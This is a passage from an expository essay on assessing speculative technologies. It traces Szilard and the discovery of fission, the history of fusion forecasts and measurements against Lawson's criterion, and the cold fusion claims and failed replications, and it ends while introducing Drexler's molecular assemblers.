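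He also considered a reaction in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two, but this uses up 1.67 MeV each time. A neutron with 10 MeV would produce two with about 4.2 MeV each, and those would produce four with about 1.2 MeV each, too little to continue the reaction.

A physicist who read all this in 1935 could reasonably have put it aside. Szilard needed an element with a property that no element was known to have, and he relied on hypothetical particles instead. Most of the patent describes a device that would not have worked.

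There is a case for Szilard, though. The atomic masses published at the time implied that the beryllium reaction would release energy, so he was relying on other people's mistaken measurements. Anderson also recalls that physicists thought beryllium was unstable in the way Szilard needed. Szilard named uranium as another candidate, and in a March 1934 patent application he described chains made only of ordinary neutrons. He also wrote that the material could explode if it was thicker than some critical value. His colleagues had not read the patent, so its errors cannot be why they rejected him. On this view, they rejected him because they did not believe that atomic energy was possible.

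The last point is fair, but the mention of uranium deserves less credit. Szilard suspected uranium because it emits alpha particles, which does not show that a neutron can split it or that neutrons will come out. Uranium is also easy to pick from his list now that we know the answer.

Szilard's best proposal was to test the elements one by one for extra neutrons. The Russian physicist Lev Landau saw the same possibility in 1934, when he said that "one is all set" if somebody finds a reaction in which neutrons release more neutrons. But Szilard found British physicists unenthusiastic about the search. Rejecting his device was reasonable, but refusing to look for a better material was harder to justify, because the search would have been fairly cheap.

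### Indium, uranium and the missing neutrons

Physicists were already splitting uranium in the mid-1930s without knowing it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and found several new kinds of radioactivity, which they took as signs of heavier elements. Chemists in Berlin and Paris spent the next few years trying to identify these elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack was almost alone in suspecting that the uranium nuclei might have broken into large pieces.

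Szilard had meanwhile turned to indium, which seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says that two weeks of experiments in Rochester, New York, showed he could explain this without supposing that neutrons split indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work.

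Anderson dates the discovery of fission to the next day. In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were trying to isolate what they thought was radium from uranium bombarded with neutrons. They used barium to carry it out of solution, then tried to separate the two. The radioactivity stayed with the barium, which meant that the supposed radium was itself barium. Barium is a little over half as heavy as uranium, so the uranium nucleus must have broken into two large pieces. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained how a neutron could make the nucleus stretch like a drop of liquid and snap. They calculated that each split releases about 200 MeV, nearly twelve times as much as splitting lithium.

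Eugene Wigner told Szilard the news of fission in Princeton in early January 1939. Szilard saw at once that the fragments would have too many neutrons for their charge and should release some. In a letter quoted in the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he wrote that the discovery revived "all the hopes and fears" he had felt in 1934 and 1935. He reinstated his patent by telegram on 26 January and by letter on 2 February.

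Robert Oppenheimer changed his mind even faster. When the physicist Luis Alvarez told him about fission, Oppenheimer offered a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the electrical pulses from the fragments on Alvarez's oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power plants and bombs.

Nobody had yet observed neutrons from fission. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from Oxford. Together the radium and beryllium gave off slow neutrons. If uranium exposed to them gave off fast neutrons, those had to come from fission. Szilard and Walter Zinn ran the experiment at Columbia University on 3 March 1939 and saw fast neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi, who had moved to Columbia, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris also found them. Experiments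 that spring gave averages of 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct figure is about 2.5.

An average of more than one neutron per fission does not guarantee a chain reaction, because some neutrons escape through the surface or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. If each fission releases 2.5 neutrons, about 40 per cent of them must cause another fission for k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, to reach 1. Slow neutrons split uranium best, but water, the obvious choice for slowing them, absorbs too many, so Fermi and Szilard turned to graphite. In autumn 1941 Fermi's group built a column of graphite and uranium oxide 11 feet high and measured k at 0.87, so about 35 per cent of the neutrons were causing another fission. Anderson, a member of the group, recalled that they could think of enough improvements in purity, density and layout to make a k above 1 look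 likely. On 2 December 1942 their reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction.

### Ten per cent

Some weeks before the March experiment, Szilard wanted to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret from Germany. He asked the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi, and Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission emitted neutrons and could be used to make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying from pneumonia, he would get excited about it.

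The story comes from Szilard's later recollection, so the wording may not be exact. Rabi had publicly agreed with Rutherford about atomic energy in 1933, and he did not dispute Fermi's estimate now. His point was that an unlikely claim may still be unsafe to ignore, because that depends on the stakes as well as the likelihood. By the C/L rule from the first section, a 10 per cent chance justifies any precaution that costs less than a tenth of the harm it would prevent. An atomic bomb in Hitler's hands would have done so much harm that a $2,000 experiment would have been worth funding even if the chance were far lower.

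Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent also had some evidence behind it, since there was a physical reason to expect fission to release neutrons. An afternoon's work could show whether it did, and the stakes were high enough to make the test worth running immediately, even at a low probability.

Physicists found it harder to agree on precautions that demanded more of them. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work and taking every precaution. Szilard wanted physicists in Britain, France and America to stop publishing on the subject. Fermi disagreed but was ready to accept the majority's view. Then the Paris team published its results, and Columbia decided to publish too.

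Szilard sometimes made the opposite mistake of treating a danger as evidence. In July 1939 he convinced himself with some simple calculations that a chain reaction would work in graphite and natural uranium. Anderson writes that hard evidence was lacking and that Szilard argued it would be "too risky" to assume anything else. That summer Szilard drafted a letter for Einstein to send to President Roosevelt in which he called a chain reaction "almost certain", although nobody had yet measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs. The fear of a German bomb was an excellent reason to buy graphite and measure its absorption, but it was not evidence that a chain reaction would work. The government provided $6,000, and in 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that the absorption was low enough.

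### The four questions at three dates

| Question | September 1933 | Mid-December 1938 | March 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a known law forbid it? | No | No | No |
| Does a working specimen exist? | Radioactive decay and the stars release nuclear energy, but nobody has seen a chain reaction | No change | Single fissions release neutrons, but nobody has sustained a chain |
| Is there a route with named missing steps? | Only Szilard's idea: find an element that multiplies neutrons | The same idea, after beryllium and indium have failed | Yes: use uranium and reduce the loss of neutrons |
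| Is there a progress measure, and is it moving? | The energy return from proton beams, which is tiny | No useful change | Neutrons per fission, with k as the next thing to measure |

No known law of physics forbade atomic energy at any point in this period, so the absence of such a law did not help anyone predict what would happen. Between 1933 and 1938, the prospects of finding a way to release the energy came to look slightly worse. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, said in 1936 that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. By December 1938 even Szilard had given up. Anyone who extrapolated from those five years would have been most pessimistic in the week fission was discovered. The doubters' mistake was therefore closer to Clarke's failure of imagination than to Newcomb's failure of nerve, although the evidence of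 fission had been in their laboratories for years.

By March 1939 physicists had a material, a list of the ways neutrons could be lost, and a number that had to exceed 1 for a chain reaction to grow. A sceptic now had to argue that too many neutrons would be lost, and experiments could settle that. Physicists still did not know how long the work would take. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally expected a weapon to be built by the next generation, if at all. The United States tested one in July 1945.

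## Fusion power and cold fusion

Rutherford called atomic power moonshine in September 1933. Within a year, he and two colleagues at Cambridge fired deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, at more deuterium and saw the nuclei merge. This process, fusion, releases energy by joining light nuclei, whereas fission releases it by splitting heavy ones. Physicists produced fusion more than four years before anyone recognised fission. Fission reactors have supplied electricity since the 1950s, but nobody has built a fusion power plant.

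Fusion is harder because hydrogen nuclei, unlike neutrons, carry an electric charge. They repel each other and must collide very fast to fuse. An accelerator can make them fast enough, but nearly all of them miss, as Cockcroft and Walton's protons did, and lose their energy without fusing. The alternative is to heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees and hold it together, so that nuclei that miss once get many more chances to collide. At such temperatures, electrons come loose from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma.

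The Sun shows that fusion can release energy, but it is a poor model for a power plant. Its gravity holds the plasma together, which no machine can imitate, and it fuses ordinary hydrogen very slowly. A cubic metre of the Sun's core gives off about 280 watts, less than the same volume of resting human bodies. At that rate, a plant would need about 3.6 million cubic metres of core to produce a gigawatt of heat. Hydrogen bombs have released fusion energy much faster since 1952, but they need a fission bomb to set them off.

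### Lawson's number

In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic research centre at Harwell, worked out what a useful fusion device would have to achieve. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) retraces his argument. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus with 3.5 MeV of energy and a neutron with 14.1 MeV. The neutron escapes, while the helium nucleus can stay in the plasma and heat it.

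Lawson first compared this heating with the energy that a hot plasma radiates away. Both increase with the square of the density, so which is larger depends only on temperature. Physicists measure plasma temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. Heating overtakes radiation at 4.3 keV, or about 50 million degrees. Below that temperature, a plasma of this kind cannot keep itself hot.

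A real plasma also leaks heat. The energy confinement time, τ, is the energy in the plasma divided by the rate at which it leaks out. If we ignore radiation, the plasma keeps itself hot when

n²⟨σv⟩E/4 ≥ 3nT/τ

The left side is the heating in each cubic metre. Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, E is the helium nucleus's 3.5 MeV, and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily nuclei react at temperature T. The right side is the heat content divided by the confinement time. Rearranging gives

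nTτ ≥ 12T²/(⟨σv⟩E)

The left side is now the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. Between about 10 and 20 keV, ⟨σv⟩ rises roughly as T², so the right side stays near 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Density times temperature is a pressure, so the condition is equivalent to holding the plasma at about ten atmospheres for one second. A plasma that meets the condition has reached ignition. Lawson set a lower standard for usefulness, an energy gain of 2.

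Engineers can meet Lawson's criterion in very different ways. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, will use magnetic fields to hold a thin plasma of about 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, with a planned confinement time of 3.7 seconds. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California crushes a tiny capsule with lasers. In one 2021 experiment, it reached about 1.6 × 10³¹ nuclei per cubic metre for less than a ten-billionth of a second. Physicists could use Lawson's criterion to measure how far each machine fell short, instead of asking whether controlled fusion was possible.

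The triple product can mislead, though. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) warn in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that density and confinement time can make up for each other but temperature cannot. NIF had almost the same triple product in August 2017 as in August 2021, but the share of laser energy returned rose from about 3 per cent to about 70 per cent because the fuel was more than twice as hot. The measure also covers only the plasma, not whether the walls will last, where the tritium will come from or what the electricity will cost.

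### Promises and measurements

Homi Bhabha, an Indian physicist, made the most famous forecast in August 1955, when he opened a United Nations conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. He predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy "within the next two decades". He reasoned that no basic scientific knowledge showed this to be impossible, and that fewer than fifteen years had passed since Fermi's first reactor (reprinted in IAEA (2008), an anniversary booklet by the International Atomic Energy Agency).

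The first reason was sound but gave him no basis for predicting a date. For the second, he assumed that fusion would develop like fission, but fission had not required Fermi to heat anything to 100 million degrees. Time's *The Atomic Future* reports that some scientists at the conference thought Bhabha too optimistic, while he insisted he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project. According to Modern Power Systems, Bhabha answered "Twenty minus two" when someone at the next Geneva conference asked him how long it would take now.

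Early in 1958, Sir John Cockcroft, the head of Harwell, told reporters he was "90 per cent certain" that fusion was taking place in a British machine called ZETA. His evidence was neutrons, which deuterium gives off when it fuses. One newspaper announced "A sun of our own". Within months, the ZETA physicists found that the neutrons came from a few nuclei that instabilities had accelerated, rather than from a uniformly hot plasma. Nobody could expect a net gain in energy that way. The plasma was at about 1 million degrees, roughly a fiftieth of Lawson's minimum.

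The experts were more cautious by the end of the September 1958 conference. Cockcroft agreed with his colleague Peter Thonemann that it might take ten years to get as much energy from fusion as went in, and at least ten more to find out whether an economic power station was feasible. Edward Teller, who had led work on the hydrogen bomb, expected it to take longer. He compared fusion with flight a hundred years earlier, when people still had to understand turbulent air. The first powered flight came forty-five years after that, in 1903, so his comparison would put the first fusion device in 2003.

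The table lists some of these dates with the best triple product any magnetic machine had reached by then. The measurements come from Wurzel and Hsu, and the last column is 3 × 10²¹ divided by each measurement.

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Best triple product so far (keV·s/m³) | Factor still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | As much energy out as in after perhaps ten years | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ (ZETA, 1957) | 3,300,000 |
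| 1976 | US plan: a demonstration plant in 1990, in 2005 or never, depending on the budget | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ (PLT, 1976) | 940 |
| 2006 | ITER's first plasma in 2016 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ (TFTR, 1995) | 4 |
| 2016 | ITER's first plasma in 2025 | No change | 4 |
| 2024 | ITER's first plasma in 2034, and deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039 | No change | 4 |

Between 1957 and 1995 the record rose about 880,000-fold, doubling every 1.9 years. It then stopped rising, when it needed to increase only by another factor of 4. ITER's designers are aiming for 7.4 × 10²¹, more than nine times the record of TFTR, an American machine. That increase would have taken about six years at the old rate, but will take forty-four on the current schedule.

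Progress stalled mainly because the next machine had to be so large. A plasma stores heat in its volume and loses it through its surface, so a larger one stays hot for longer. The square-cube law that Newcomb used to argue against aeroplanes therefore favours large fusion machines. After TFTR and its European rival JET, the next machine of the same kind was so large that several governments had to share the cost and agree on who would make each part. The triple product had tracked what plasma physicists could learn from machines they could afford, so nobody could have predicted from it that the next machine would take decades.

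Defenders of fusion reply that forecasters had assumed funding that never came, and this explains some of the delay. The 1976 American plan projected a plant in 1990 under its largest budget and none under its smallest, and US spending never approached the levels required for the plan's faster schedules. The rest of the delay is evidence that people underestimated the engineering, since Bhabha attached no funding condition to his forecast and ITER missed its dates with its money largely committed.

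### More energy out than the laser put in

NIF reached the old goal of break-even by compressing its fuel instead of holding it in a magnetic field. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal container, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule a few millimetres across, and the rest of the capsule collapses inwards, compressing the deuterium and tritium inside. The centre becomes hot enough to fuse, and if fusion there produces enough heat, it spreads outwards before the fuel flies apart.

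On 5 December 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to the target and fusion released 3.15 MJ, according to Tech Briefs' *NIF Laser Systems Chief Engineer to Discuss Historic Fusion Ignition Achievement*. The target gain, the fusion energy divided by the laser energy, was about 1.5. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs NIF, wrote in the peer-reviewed account that no fusion scheme had unambiguously achieved this before (quoted in LLNL (2024)). Thonemann had hoped to reach break-even within ten years, but it took sixty-four.

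The laboratory has since improved on this. LLNL's *National Ignition Facility* (2026) reports fusion yields of 5.2 MJ in February 2024 and 8.6 MJ on 7 April 2025. The lasers delivered 2.08 MJ in the 2025 shot, for a gain of 4.13. A Russian report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), still listed 8.6 MJ as the record in late November 2026. It describes a capsule in which the amount of tungsten in the shell changes gradually instead of abruptly, which reduces mixing between shell and fuel. In two experiments, this capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the older design.

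All these gains leave out the energy used to run the lasers. *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (Physics Today) gives this as about 300 MJ from the grid per shot, and *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) gives more than 300 to 400 MJ. Even with the lower figure, the fusion yield was about 1 per cent of the grid energy in 2022 and just under 3 per cent in 2025, when it reached a record 8.6 MJ, or about 2.4 kilowatt-hours.

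A laser power plant breaks even on electricity when

gain × laser efficiency × efficiency of turning heat into electricity = 1

NIF's lasers delivered about 0.7 per cent of the energy they drew from the grid to the target. With lasers like these, a plant that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would need a gain of about 370 to break even, with no electricity left to sell. With lasers that were 10 per cent efficient, it would need a gain of 25. Wurzel and Hsu think that practical laser fusion needs a gain of at least 100, and magnetic fusion at least 20. The highest gain from magnetic fusion is JET's 0.63, in 1997. In 2023 JET released 69 MJ in a single experiment, eight times NIF's record, but at a gain of only 0.37.

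NIF's builders designed it for nuclear weapons research, so its poor efficiency does not show what a purpose-built power plant could do. Such a plant would still need to avoid NIF's practical problems. NIF's director, Gordon Brunton, reported more damage to its optics and a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*). A plant would have to fire several times a second, with a new capsule each time. It would also have to make its own tritium, which is radioactive and scarce, by exposing lithium to neutrons.

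### ITER and the private companies in 2026

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine the plasma. *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, attributes part of the project's latest delay to cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in cooling pipes. Chlorine left over from silver plating, combined with stresses from bending and welding, caused the cracks. The project decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to remove a reactor section that had already been installed. The delay has added about 5 billion euros to the cost.

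Assembly has gone better since. Crews installed the sixth of the ring's nine sections almost six months ahead of the revised schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). In October, World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that the last European part of the vessel had arrived. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) says that the seventh section went in on 25 and 26 November and that the last two are due by the middle of 2027. ITER will test whether a large plasma can give ten times the heating power put into it, but it will not generate electricity even if it works perfectly.

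Private companies promise to be faster. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* counts 66 private projects in early 2026, 35 of them in the United States. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building SPARC, a smaller tokamak with much stronger magnets. Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027, with a projected triple product close to ITER's. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. In February 2026 it became the first private company to report measurable deuterium-tritium fusion, at 150 million degrees, but temperature is only one of the three factors in the triple product.

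Two other companies are building on NIF's approach of compressing fuel. Inertia Enterprises (2026) has raised $450 million and licensed nearly 200 of Livermore's patents. Pacific Fusion began building a $1 billion campus in New Mexico in August, which the US nuclear weapons agency confirmed (NNSA (2026)). Pacific Fusion promises "net facility gain" by 2030, meaning that its machine will produce more fusion energy than it stores before the shot. This is a much harder test than NIF's target gain, though it still leaves out the energy lost in turning heat into electricity.

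Investors can check such promises against published measurements. In the 2025 compilation, Tokamak Energy's best triple product is about 500 times short of ignition and Zap Energy's is about 2,500 times short, both from 2022 results. The companies chose their designs partly because they expect the resulting plants to be cheaper. Wurzel and Hsu caution that advocates sometimes overstate a triple product by using the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time.

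### What Pons and Fleischmann announced

In March 1989 two electrochemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion in a jar at about room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. They thought the deuterium nuclei became so crowded inside the metal that they fused.

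Their main evidence was heat beyond what they had supplied as electricity. They reported more than 10 watts of this excess heat per cubic centimetre of palladium, for more than 100 hours, and argued that no chemical reaction could store so much energy. They also reported some tritium and about 40,000 neutrons a second.

Nobody knew of a mechanism that could do this. Deuterium nuclei in an ordinary molecule almost never fuse, even though they sit close together, and the nuclei in palladium are no closer. *Inclusion of phonon exchange in a nuclear matrix element*, a theoretical paper sympathetic to the claim, estimates that about 10¹² reactions a second would be needed, which it says is "tens of orders of magnitude" faster than the highest rate possible in a molecule.

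### One watt of deuterium fusion

A physicist could test the claim without knowing why the nuclei might fuse, because the products of deuterium fusion were familiar. About half the time, two deuterium nuclei produce tritium and a proton, with 4.03 MeV of energy. The other half of the time they produce helium-3 and a neutron, with 3.27 MeV. The number of neutrons that come with one watt of heat follows in three steps:

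1. The average reaction releases 3.65 MeV, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules.
2. One watt is one joule a second, so it takes about 1.7 × 10¹² reactions a second.
3. Half of these give a neutron, so the cell emits about 0.9 × 10¹² neutrons a second, or roughly a million million.

A cold fusion cell producing even one watt would have emitted too many neutrons to miss. Proctor (2026), in *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*, reports that the Californian company Fuse claimed an industry record of 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in a single shot. A one-watt cell would emit that many every second and a half, and anyone who worked beside it without shielding could receive a fatal dose within hours. Pons and Fleischmann's neutron count was about 20 million times too low for one watt, and physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon showed that the radiation spectrum used to support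 that count could not be right.

ZETA had produced neutrons from the wrong process. In Utah, the reported heat came with almost none of the neutrons that fusion should produce. Later experiments showed the same mismatch. *Critical Review of Theoretical Models for Anomalous Effects (Cold Fusion)* notes that the reported heat was about 100,000 times what the detected tritium could account for. The energy in the tritium was about 100 million times the energy in the neutrons, although ordinary fusion makes tritium and neutrons in nearly equal numbers.

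The arithmetic rules out ordinary deuterium fusion, and Pons and Fleischmann themselves said that most of the heat must come from an unknown nuclear process. Later supporters suggested that two deuterium nuclei might form ordinary helium-4 without releasing a neutron. This happens about once in ten million fusions, but the helium then releases nearly 24 MeV as a gamma ray, which detectors would also have picked up. Supporters therefore have to assume that the metal absorbs the energy as vibrations. Each vibration in palladium carries only a few hundredths of an electronvolt, so each fusion would have to spread its energy across hundreds of millions of vibrations before the helium could release it in any of the usual ways. Supporters thus had to change the known rate, products and radiation of deuterium fusion all at once.

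### Attempts to repeat it

Hundreds of laboratories tried the experiment in 1989 because it needed little more than palladium, heavy water and a power supply. A few announced success. The Georgia Institute of Technology reported neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector had responded to heat. Teams at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and at Harwell, which Fleischmann had advised, found neither excess heat nor nuclear products. The Caltech chemists also pointed out that the temperature in an unstirred cell is uneven, so a badly placed thermometer can give a false reading of excess heat.

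In November 1989, a US Department of Energy panel reported that the evidence for a new nuclear process was not persuasive. It advised against a special research programme but was open to modest support for careful experiments.

Believers kept working, and in 1992 scientists presented about 30 new heat measurements at a conference in Nagoya, including one of 32 watts. Such a list is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 600 teams try an experiment and one in twenty makes a mistake that resembles excess heat, about 30 teams will report success. The supporters' best reply was that the effect requires an unusually high ratio of deuterium to palladium, at least about 0.85 atoms to one, and that the failed attempts had not reached it. That is a reasonable explanation for some failures, but it should have led to a recipe that worked for other teams. *Enhancement Mechanisms of Low Energy Nuclear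 Reactions*, another sympathetic paper, counts more than 3,000 publications and still names poor reproducibility as a main reason why scientists do not accept the field.

The Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again in 2004, with 18 reviewers. According to *Two-level systems coupled to an oscillator*, which assumes that the heat is real, most comments on excess power were favourable. According to the department's own summary, the reviewers split about evenly on whether the heat was real. Two-thirds of those who judged the evidence for nuclear reactions did not find it conclusive, and only one reviewer found it convincing. Nearly all thought that agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals, which is a much smaller concession than accepting the effect.

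Google later funded the kind of careful search the reviewers had wanted. Starting in 2015, about 30 researchers investigated several of the best-known claims, and Nature published their results in 2019. They found no evidence of cold fusion. They also had great difficulty packing palladium with as much deuterium as supporters say it needs, so they could not exclude an effect under those conditions. This leaves a small gap in the evidence, but thirty years earlier Pons and Fleischmann had claimed an effect large enough to heat water.

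### A discovery accepted without a theory

The lack of a known mechanism is not enough to dismiss a claim such as cold fusion, as the history of superconductors shows. A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, and until 1986 every known one had to be colder than about 23 degrees above absolute zero (23 K). The standard theory, from 1957, explained how vibrations in the metal bind electrons into pairs. Many physicists thought this pairing could not work much above 30 K.

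In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, saw signs of superconductivity at about 30 K in a ceramic of barium, lanthanum, copper and oxygen. They titled their paper "Possible high Tc superconductivity". The standard theory did not predict the result, and no other theory explained it. A group in Tokyo reproduced it before the end of the year and also found that the material expels magnetic fields, which distinguishes a superconductor from a merely good conductor. Early in 1987 teams in Houston and Alabama found a related ceramic that superconducted at 93 K. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October, and physicists still disagree about the mechanism.

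Other laboratories could bake the ceramic from ordinary powders and get the same result, usually within weeks. Two separate tests showed that it was superconducting. The effect also grew as more people worked on it, whereas effects produced by mistakes tend to shrink as measurements improve. SPARC's design is now based on strong magnets made from these ceramics. Physicists had likewise accepted in 1903 that radium gives off heat, decades before they could explain radioactive decay.

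Cold fusion needed stronger evidence than the ceramic superconductors did, but its evidence was weaker. Superconductivity was already known, and the ceramics only extended it to a higher temperature by some unknown means. Cold fusion required a familiar reaction to stop producing its familiar products. A claim that has no such conflict with theory can also fail replication. In 2023 a Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, and within weeks other laboratories traced its odd behaviour to an impurity.

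### What a mechanism establishes

A mechanism gives a claim some credibility before anyone has a working device, and critics can use it to work out what to measure. Physicists could calculate from the fusion reaction how hot and dense a plasma had to be, and how many neutrons they should detect if a claim of fusion were true. Without a mechanism, a claim rests entirely on the experiment, so a failed replication weakens it much more.

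Knowing the mechanism was not enough to predict when a fusion plant would work, what it would cost, or whether it would ever compete with other sources of electricity. Bhabha was right about the physics, but the date he predicted will be at least half a century too early.

| Question | Fusion power | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Does a known law forbid it? | No | No law forbids every possible nuclear process in a metal, but known physics rules out ordinary fusion as the source of the heat |
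| Does a working specimen exist? | The Sun, hydrogen bombs and NIF's best shots, but no power plant | None that independent laboratories can reproduce |
| Is there a route with named missing steps? | Yes: higher gain, efficient lasers or larger plasmas, durable walls, a tritium supply and continuous operation | No, because nobody knows what to improve |
| Is there a progress measure, and is it moving? | The triple product stalled in tokamaks after 1995, while NIF's gain rose from 1.5 to 4.13 in under three years | Excess heat, with no reliable improvement |

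A cold fusion cell could still change the last column without any theory. The *Critical Review of Theoretical Models* points out that no known non-nuclear process can deliver more than 100 electronvolts per atom. For a cubic centimetre of palladium, that is about 1.1 MJ, enough to boil three litres of cold water. If a sealed cell with that much palladium released more heat than that with its power supply disconnected, and a second laboratory could build another that did the same, physicists would have to look for the mechanism afterwards.

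## Molecular assemblers and the dispute about speculative technology

The molecular assembler has a detailed mechanism but no experiment, the reverse of cold fusion. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, proposed machines about the size of large molecules that would make things by holding other molecules in exact positions until they bond. Chemists usually mix reactants in a liquid and let heat knock them together at random. Drexler's machines would control which molecules meet and where, so people could build objects from a plan that specifies where each atom goes.

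### From proteins to factories

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, started from living cells, which already contain molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids in the right order to make a protein. Drexler matched other parts of cells to parts of ordinary machinery. Collagen fibres work as cables, a reversible motor turns the tail of a bacterium, and a single chemical bond can serve as a bearing. He then proposed a route:

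1. Engineers learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
2. They build machines from these proteins. The machines work in water and hold reactive molecules in place.
3. The protein machines build a second generation of machines from compact, rigid materials. These can work without water, at high or low temperatures, and with molecules too reactive for a protein machine to handle.

The first step looked hard in 1981 because nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler argued that engineers did not need to, because they could choose sequences that fold predictably. Natural selection favours proteins that fold reliably, whether or not chemists can predict how. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folds predictably, about 10⁶⁰⁰ remain.

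That calculation shows that suitable proteins probably exist, but nobody could find one by trying sequences at random. Drexler relied instead on design rules, such as where to put electrically charged or water-repelling groups. He turned out to be right, and in a 1988 postscript he cited alpha-4, a protein that chemists had designed from scratch. Its folded shape was stable by 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size. Researchers could not reliably predict how natural proteins fold until around 2020, with the AI system AlphaFold.

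Drexler also considered the objection that organisms would already use such machines if they were possible, which resembles LeConte's argument from the weight of birds. He answered that this objection would also rule out the wheel. Unlike evolution, engineers don't have to proceed in small steps.

He gave the third step much less support. He pointed out that organic chemists can already make many rigid structures, and that a machine could select one bond in a large molecule by its position. He inferred from this that protein machines could build the second generation, but he did not describe a sequence of reactions that would do it.

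In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler presented the idea to a general audience and called the machine an assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares it to an industrial robot that controls when and where molecules react. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), the journalist Rudy Baum lists the promises Drexler made in the book, including pollution-free manufacturing, near-immortality and the colonisation of the solar system. Drexler also warned that self-replicating assemblers could threaten life on Earth.

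Assemblers would have to copy themselves, or something else would have to mass-produce them, because one assembler is far too slow to build anything large. Suppose it places a billion atoms a second. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so it would need 19 million years to build a 12-gram carbon object. If the assembler is made of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in one second. If every copy did the same, after 60 doublings, or one minute, there would be about 10¹⁸ assemblers weighing 23 kilograms in total, provided they never ran short of material or energy.

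Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead describes a desktop factory in which the smallest devices join molecules, larger devices join the resulting parts, and conveyors carry everything between them. The factory could make another factory, but it uses no free-roaming robots. Drexler expected it to be very productive because small parts travel shorter distances. If a part shrinks by a factor of a million and moves at the same speed, it completes each cycle a million times as fast.

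### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. The engineer picks a device that relies only on well-understood physics, replaces uncertain quantities with pessimistic values, and calculates whether the device would still work. The aim is to find a minimum for what some future technology could do, without claiming to know how to make it now. *Looking Forward*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that people could have analysed molecular nanotechnology forty years earlier but could not have built it.

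Heat provides a good example. Every molecular tool jiggles, and one that jiggles too far will put a molecule in the wrong place. If we treat the tool as a spring, the typical size of the movement in one direction is

σ = √(k_B T/s)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and s is the tool's stiffness. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so suppose that the tool makes an error when it strays more than 0.1 nanometres. At room temperature this gives:

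| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical movement (nanometres) | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.029 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 20 | 0.014 | 1 in 270 billion |

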